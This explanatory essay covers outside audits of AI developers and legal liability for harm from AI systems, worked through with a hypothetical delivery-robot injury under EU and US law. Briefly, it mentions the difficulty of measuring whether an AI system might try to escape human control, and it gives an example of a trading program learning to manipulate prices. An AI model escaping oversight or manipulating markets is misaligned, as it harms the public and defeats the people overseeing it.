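The restriction on employees matters for an audit of the stop because staff know which alarms everybody ignores, as Knight's staff ignored 97 emails. They are unlikely to volunteer this if their employer must be told about the conversation first. Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models, which is serious because Apollo Research argues that the Hugging Face incident arose long before release. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will say publicly what access it requested and whether OpenAI refused.

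### Redaction and independence

Redaction can leave the public with a conclusion and little means of checking it. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

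In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on judgements of this kind. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is persuasive about such broad risks, but much less so about a stop or a record. A drill can measure a stop's delay in seconds, and an outside team can test the record by trying to reconstruct a decision from it. A company can also publish most of these results without helping a competitor, though it might reasonably fix a slow stop before publishing the delay, which attackers could exploit.

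The assessors' independence is also in dispute. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

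METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR will disagree with a company that gives it access. It does not resolve the point about authority, because an assessor whose access depends on the company's goodwill may choose its disagreements carefully.

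Government pressure might change this a little. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic reports that it has signed the Accord and is working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, in addition to METR. A company could keep this pledge with an audit that includes stop and reconstruction drills, but also with one that only reviews its documents.

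## Using the reconstruction in a legal case

A firm can order an audit to examine its own AI system, but a person injured by that system usually starts a legal case without access to the log, the model or the auditor's findings.

Suppose that in the spring of 2027, in an EU country, a delivery robot turns out of a doorway and hits a woman who has bent down to tie her shoe. She breaks a hip. The robot's learned vision system had labelled her as a parcel. The delivery company that runs the robot had raised the robot's top speed from 6 to 12 km/h. An operator watching ten robots from an office received a warning 1.2 seconds before the impact.

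To win compensation, the pedestrian has to obtain the evidence, have a court admit it, prove that somebody was at fault or that the robot was defective, and prove that this caused her injury. She can claim negligence, arguing that somebody failed to take reasonable care, or product liability, arguing that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In a product liability claim, she does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

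The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets new rules for claims over defective products. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.

### Getting the evidence

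The robot's maker has most of the evidence. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Hospital records and a witness would probably be enough here. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so a drive of unlabelled sensor data might not be enough. The maker can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

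If the maker does not disclose what it must, the court presumes that the robot was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The duty to disclose is a major change in countries where parties could once withhold most documents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Belgium's government acknowledges the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules. The law firm also warns companies that in many EU countries they may have to hand over messages from their in-house lawyers.

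A maker cannot disclose data it never recorded. If the robot recorded its speed but not its camera images, the maker has arguably not withheld anything, and the pedestrian has to rely on the directive's other presumptions. One of these presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement, so she might argue that the missing log breaches the AI Act. But this presumption applies only if the requirement covers the robot and is meant to prevent this kind of injury, and a court could decide that a logging duty is not meant to prevent it.

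American federal courts have a separate rule for lost electronic data, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep data it should have kept for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, and the lost data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair that harm. The judge may tell the jury to assume the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the data.

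Proving that intention is difficult when software deletes files automatically. A robot that overwrites its images every 24 hours may have erased them before anyone thought of suing. The pedestrian's lawyer should therefore write to the maker and the delivery company at once, asking them to keep the images, the logs and the exact software version. After such a letter, neither can easily claim it did not expect a lawsuit. In *Benavides v. Tesla* the plaintiffs needed a hacker to find traces of the missing recording, and few claimants could count on such help.

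### Having the evidence admitted

Judges in much of continental Europe may weigh almost any evidence as they see fit, so parties there mostly dispute how much a log or replay proves. American courts first decide whether a jury may see such evidence.

Whoever offers a log as evidence must show that it is what they claim. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify in writing, instead of testifying in court, that a digital copy matches the original. The person usually checks this by comparing hashes. The certification establishes that the copy is accurate, but the robot may still have recorded events incorrectly.

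A replay needs an expert witness. Under Rule 702, the side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. That would be hard if the expert ran the robot's current software on images from the night of the accident, because the maker may have updated the software since. Several hundred runs of the original version on the original images would make a much stronger case.

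The maker might instead submit an AI system's analysis of the log, which concludes that the collision was unavoidable, without calling an expert whom the other side could question. A proposed Rule 707 would require such machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards of Rule 702 if those standards would apply to a human witness who said the same thing. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. Under the usual procedure, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

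English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records in a criminal trial. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed burdensome and most computer errors seemed easy to spot.

The Post Office cases showed the danger of this presumption. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, reported shortfalls in the accounts of local branch managers. Courts convicted more than 900 of them, many for theft or false accounting. A&O Shearman's *Legal liability of AI* describes how Horizon's records prevailed over the managers' accounts of what happened. The managers could have rebutted the presumption with evidence of faults, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had that evidence. In 2019 the High Court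 found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

It isn't even clear what the presumption means for a learned system. The robot's vision software may have run exactly as trained and still labelled a woman as a parcel. A court could reasonably presume that the clock and the speedometer worked, but it should require evidence of how often the vision system makes mistakes.

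### Proving fault when nobody knows the system's reasons

Even with all the evidence admitted, the pedestrian may be unable to say why the robot took her for a parcel. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that this kind of ignorance undermines much of American law. The argument has five steps:

1. Legal tests of intent and causation depend on what people planned, knew, believed or could have foreseen.
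2. Courts establish these things from testimony, emails and memos, and from assumptions about how people normally behave.
3. A learned system provides no such evidence. It spreads each decision across thousands of connected units, or relies on patterns in more variables than anyone can picture.
4. Its makers cannot predict what it will do, so its conduct reveals little about what they intended or could have foreseen.
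5. Claimants therefore cannot satisfy the tests, and conduct that the law would punish in a person goes unpunished when a machine is responsible.

A trading program told only to maximise profit might learn to manipulate prices. The law on manipulation generally requires a purpose of influencing prices, which the program's owner did not have. Using AI can also make it harder for users to win their own legal claims. Suppose an investor's program buys shares in a company that lied about its research. To win a fraud claim, the investor must show that they relied on the lie, but the program may have given the research no weight.

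The first two steps are sound, but the third is too strong about causation. Bathaee distinguishes "weak" black boxes, which experts can test to find out roughly which inputs matter, from "strong" ones, which nobody can analyse even afterwards. But the investor could run a counterfactual test by removing the false research figures and checking whether the program still buys the shares. Bathaee accepts that an expert could run such experiments on a saved copy of a weak black box, so in practice the obstacle to proving causation will often be that nobody kept a copy.

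The fourth step treats an unpredictable action as if it were an unforeseeable harm. The robot's maker could easily have predicted that a vision system would sometimes fail to recognise a person and that the robot would then hit somebody, although it could not have predicted that the software would label this woman as a parcel. According to a legal textbook that Bathaee cites, a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, which is much easier for the pedestrian to prove than that the maker could have foreseen this particular error.

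The argument remains strong for intent. Replays cannot reveal an intent to manipulate prices if the owner never had one. Discrimination raises the same difficulty, because under the US Constitution a person who challenges a neutral-looking government policy must prove that officials intended to discriminate. A judge who follows a biased risk score may have no such intent, and the program has none. Replays could show that the score treats two groups differently without proving that anyone intended to discriminate.

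Bathaee would deal with this by relaxing the tests according to how opaque a system is and how closely people supervise it. If a person closely supervises a readable system, the ordinary tests would apply. If nobody supervises an opaque one, the court would consider whether it was reasonable to use such a system at all. This is a sensible way to handle the robot's case, because the maker and the delivery company both chose to let it drive among pedestrians and can explain that choice in court.

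Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency in Tort Law* that autonomous machines do not cause harm by themselves. People choose the model, the training data and where the system will run, so Kim prefers the term "AI-mediated" harm. On this view, people still have control, but it is spread among many of them, and the hard part is working out whose choice mattered.

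Kim is right that a court can examine those choices without reading the network. The reply is less convincing when it relies on the claim that current systems are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output under the same conditions. Investigators often cannot reproduce all the conditions, and even if the robot's software were repeatable, its developers could still be surprised by what it did with an image they had never tested.

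### What the programmer knew in *Quoine v B2C2*

In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal resolved a question about a trading program's state of mind by looking at the person who wrote the program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, a fault cut off the price data that Quoine's own trading program needed, and most of the orders on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's software then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying the cryptocurrency ether at the best price on offer. That offer came from B2C2's program, at about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market price.

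B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place.

Four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the writing of the program until the trades. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for times when the program lacked market data. The majority found that he had not set it knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so Quoine lost on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have considered what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He would have undone them because anyone who saw that price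 would have realised that something had gone wrong.

The majority could use this approach because a person had chosen the price and could explain why. The judges stressed that the program was deterministic and did only what it had been programmed to do. If a learned system had set the price, no person would have chosen it. A court could still consider what the developers knew from their tests, but this would reward developers for testing little, since they would then know little. Mance's approach would be easier to apply to a learned system because it depends on how the result would look to a person, not on how the program reached it.

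### Judging an overseer who had no time

The delivery company may try to blame the operator, who received a warning and did not stop the robot. In negligence cases, courts compare a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. At 12 km/h the robot covered the last four metres in 1.2 seconds, less than half the time an average driver needs to take over from an automated car. A reasonable operator would probably have failed to stop it too. English and American courts also make allowances for people who act in a sudden emergency they did not create.

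Even if the operator was careless, for example by watching a film, the pedestrian would have to prove that an attentive operator would have prevented the injury. She could not prove this if the warning was the first sign of danger. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, Rafaela Vasquez had a few seconds in which an attentive driver could have responded. This part of the case can therefore depend on the record of what the operator saw and when.

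The company's own choices are a better target. American courts sometimes judge precautions with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that keeping the robots at 6 km/h would cost the company €30,000 a year in slower deliveries and prevent one injury like this every two years, and that each injury costs €100,000. The burden is €30,000 and the expected loss is 0.5 × €100,000 = €50,000, so raising the speed was negligent.

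Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to overseers and finds that it fails. If a hospital uses a program because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, the doctor cannot check its answer, however hard they try. The burden is effectively infinite, so the doctor is not negligent, and possibly no one is. Htin would therefore move the duty to the organisations that develop and deploy the system. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge without designing the job around what people can do, which includes training them for the system's failures. A developer would have to disprove negligence after an unexplained injury. Both would have to watch for problems after launch.

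The duty on deployers fits the robot case well, because the company gave one person ten robots and a warning that came too late. Htin's proposal for developers is weaker. It would treat following a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as initial evidence of reasonable care. Texas already protects some developers on this basis. But a developer can complete the paperwork without testing its robot on people who are bending down, so courts should give more weight to test results than to compliance documents.

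In most legal systems, an employer has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so the pedestrian has little reason to sue the operator personally. In a product claim, the directive prevents the maker from reducing what it owes her by blaming the operator. The maker can try to recover some of the money from the delivery company later.

### Proving a defect instead

In a product liability claim, the pedestrian does not have to prove what anyone knew. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. A robot made for pavements should recognise people, including those bending down.

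A human courier would hardly have mistaken her for a parcel, but other robots might have, so it matters which the court compares this robot with. A&O Shearman suggests that courts may have to judge an AI system against other AI systems instead of a reasonable person, since a self-driving car may cause fewer deaths overall but still crash in snow that a human driver could have managed. This standard would be fair to a robot that is generally safer than a courier, but if every robot were prone to the same mistake, none would fall below it.

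The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Besides the presumption for withheld evidence and the one for a breach of safety rules, the directive has three that could help her:

- If an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, the court presumes a defect.
- If she has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes the causal link.
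- If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever of them she cannot prove.

The third presumption is the most important for opaque systems. Complexity alone does not trigger it, though Htin describes it as if it did. The pedestrian must also show that a defect is likely, and a replay is a good way to do that. If the vision system mislabels bending people in 30 of 200 test scenes and standing people in none, she has strong evidence even without knowing why it happens. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that a passer-by had covered the camera.

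The maker can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that the failure surprised the maker, as failures of learned systems often do, is not enough. In this case, a few hundred photographs of people tying their shoes would have revealed the defect. If a later update under the maker's control made the robot dangerous, the maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that it was safe when sold.

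The directive does not cover many of the people AI systems harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. This excludes the furniture maker whose agent ordered too much oak, the car rental firms that lost their bookings at PocketOS, and anyone wrongly refused a loan by a bank.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for those cases where the claim is based on fault. Kim describes its main device, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right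 replied that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left. For now, a claim that the delivery company was careless depends on each country's law.

### Where the new rules apply

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft laws. Another seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no publicly known progress.

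Germany has since caught up. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced that the German parliament would vote on modernising product liability law on 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the bill had passed that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) states that the German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

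The delay matters because a person generally cannot rely on an EU directive itself against a private company. If the robot hit the pedestrian in a country that had not yet passed a new law, she would have to sue under the old one, which the judge would interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not let makers rely on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed easier conditions for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. The directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether countries can do it.

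### Whether strict liability removes the need for reasons

People often describe product liability as strict because the claimant need not prove carelessness, but she must still prove a defect. A legislature could go further and make whoever runs a robot pay for any injury it causes. The pedestrian would then have much less to prove:

| Ground | What she must prove about the defendant or robot | What causal link she must prove |
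|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care | Reasonable care would have prevented the injury |
| Product liability | The robot was less safe than people may expect | The defect caused the injury |
| Full strict liability | The defendant ran the robot | The robot caused the injury |

Under full strict liability, nobody would have to find out why the robot labelled her as a parcel. She would still need evidence that this robot hit her and that the impact, not an earlier fall, broke her hip. A basic recorder and her medical records could establish both.

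Bathaee opposes a general rule of strict liability. Such a rule is supposed to encourage precautions and insurance, but a company that cannot predict what its system will do cannot take the right precautions or judge how much insurance to buy. Large companies could absorb the risk, while new ones might stay out of the market. Htin adds that strict liability could discourage people from publishing open-source models, because they might have to pay for every misuse.

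The point about precautions is weaker than it seems, because the delivery company did not need to predict the wrong label to know that a robot injures people less badly at 6 km/h than at 12. Strict liability would give it a reason to choose the lower speed, just as fear of a ruinous bill gives the furniture maker a reason to cap its timber orders. The worry about small companies is more serious, though compulsory insurance, as for cars, would spread the cost. Bathaee also accepts that the user or creator should pay even without negligence in dangerous settings such as surgery. Strict liability matters most in those settings, and his position there is close to it.

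New Zealand goes further still. A&O Shearman points out that anyone injured in an accident there, including a visitor, can claim compensation without proving fault. Injured people get money quickly, but nobody has much reason to reconstruct the accident, so a regulator would have to investigate faults that lawsuits might otherwise have revealed.

### Proving causation when several parties contributed

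Suppose the record is complete, and replays show that a sharper camera image, better training or a top speed of 6 km/h would each have prevented the injury. The image quality, the training and the top speed are then all causes, just as gravity, a badly built wall and the route a passer-by took can all cause a brick to hit them in Kim's example. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and the conduct of several parties can meet it. Where two or more companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

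Now suppose the robot stored its labels but not its images. Experts can only estimate what went wrong:

| Possible cause | Responsible party | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The vision software misread a clear image | Robot maker | 45% |
| The camera was faulty | Camera supplier | 35% |
| Nobody had cleaned the lens | Delivery company | 20% |

Many courts hold a party liable only if it more likely than not caused the injury. If her loss is €100,000 and she sues each party separately under that rule, she gets nothing, although one of them certainly caused the injury. Kim describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which each party pays according to the probability that it was responsible. The maker would owe €45,000, the supplier €35,000 and the delivery company €20,000. She would be fully compensated, but two of the three would be paying for an injury they had not caused.

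Product liability offers a simpler solution because the maker is responsible for defective components that it built into the robot. She does not have to choose between the software and the camera, which together account for 80%, and can claim the full amount from the maker. This addresses much of Kim's concern about harm involving many parties, if one company assembles the product. It helps less when an accident involves separate services that nobody has combined into one product, as is common with AI agents. It also helps less in countries such as Germany, where judges generally have to be convinced of a fact, not just find it more likely than not.

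Replays can supply the probabilities, as in the oak example. The expert should explain to the court the assumptions behind those probabilities, because opposing lawyers will attack them.

### Decisions that must come with reasons

The pedestrian can win her case without learning why the robot mislabelled her. But people turned down by a bank, employer or public authority often need to know the reasons, and several laws give them a right to an explanation.

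In the leading European case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the agency would not fully explain its method, which it considered a trade secret.

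In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, could be enough. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may see.

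This is a practical standard for an opaque system, because an agency can vary the inputs without knowing how the model works. But the agency could choose the least embarrassing of several true counterfactuals. An authority that receives the full information can check for this, while the customer usually cannot.

Article 86 of the AI Act also entitles people to have the deployer clearly explain an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions based on most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in the Austrian case, it can apply even if a human made the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it will probably have little practical effect before December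 2027, when the duties for these high-risk systems begin.

In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on how lenders that use AI should meet their duty to give accurate reasons for a refusal. It said they could tick a reason on the standard form only if that reason accurately reflected what the model had relied on. Guda and colleagues report that the Bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but that the duty itself is in a binding regulation, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. A lender therefore still breaks the rule if it writes "insufficient income" when its model mainly counted the applicant's short time at an address, even if the lender did not know what the model had done.
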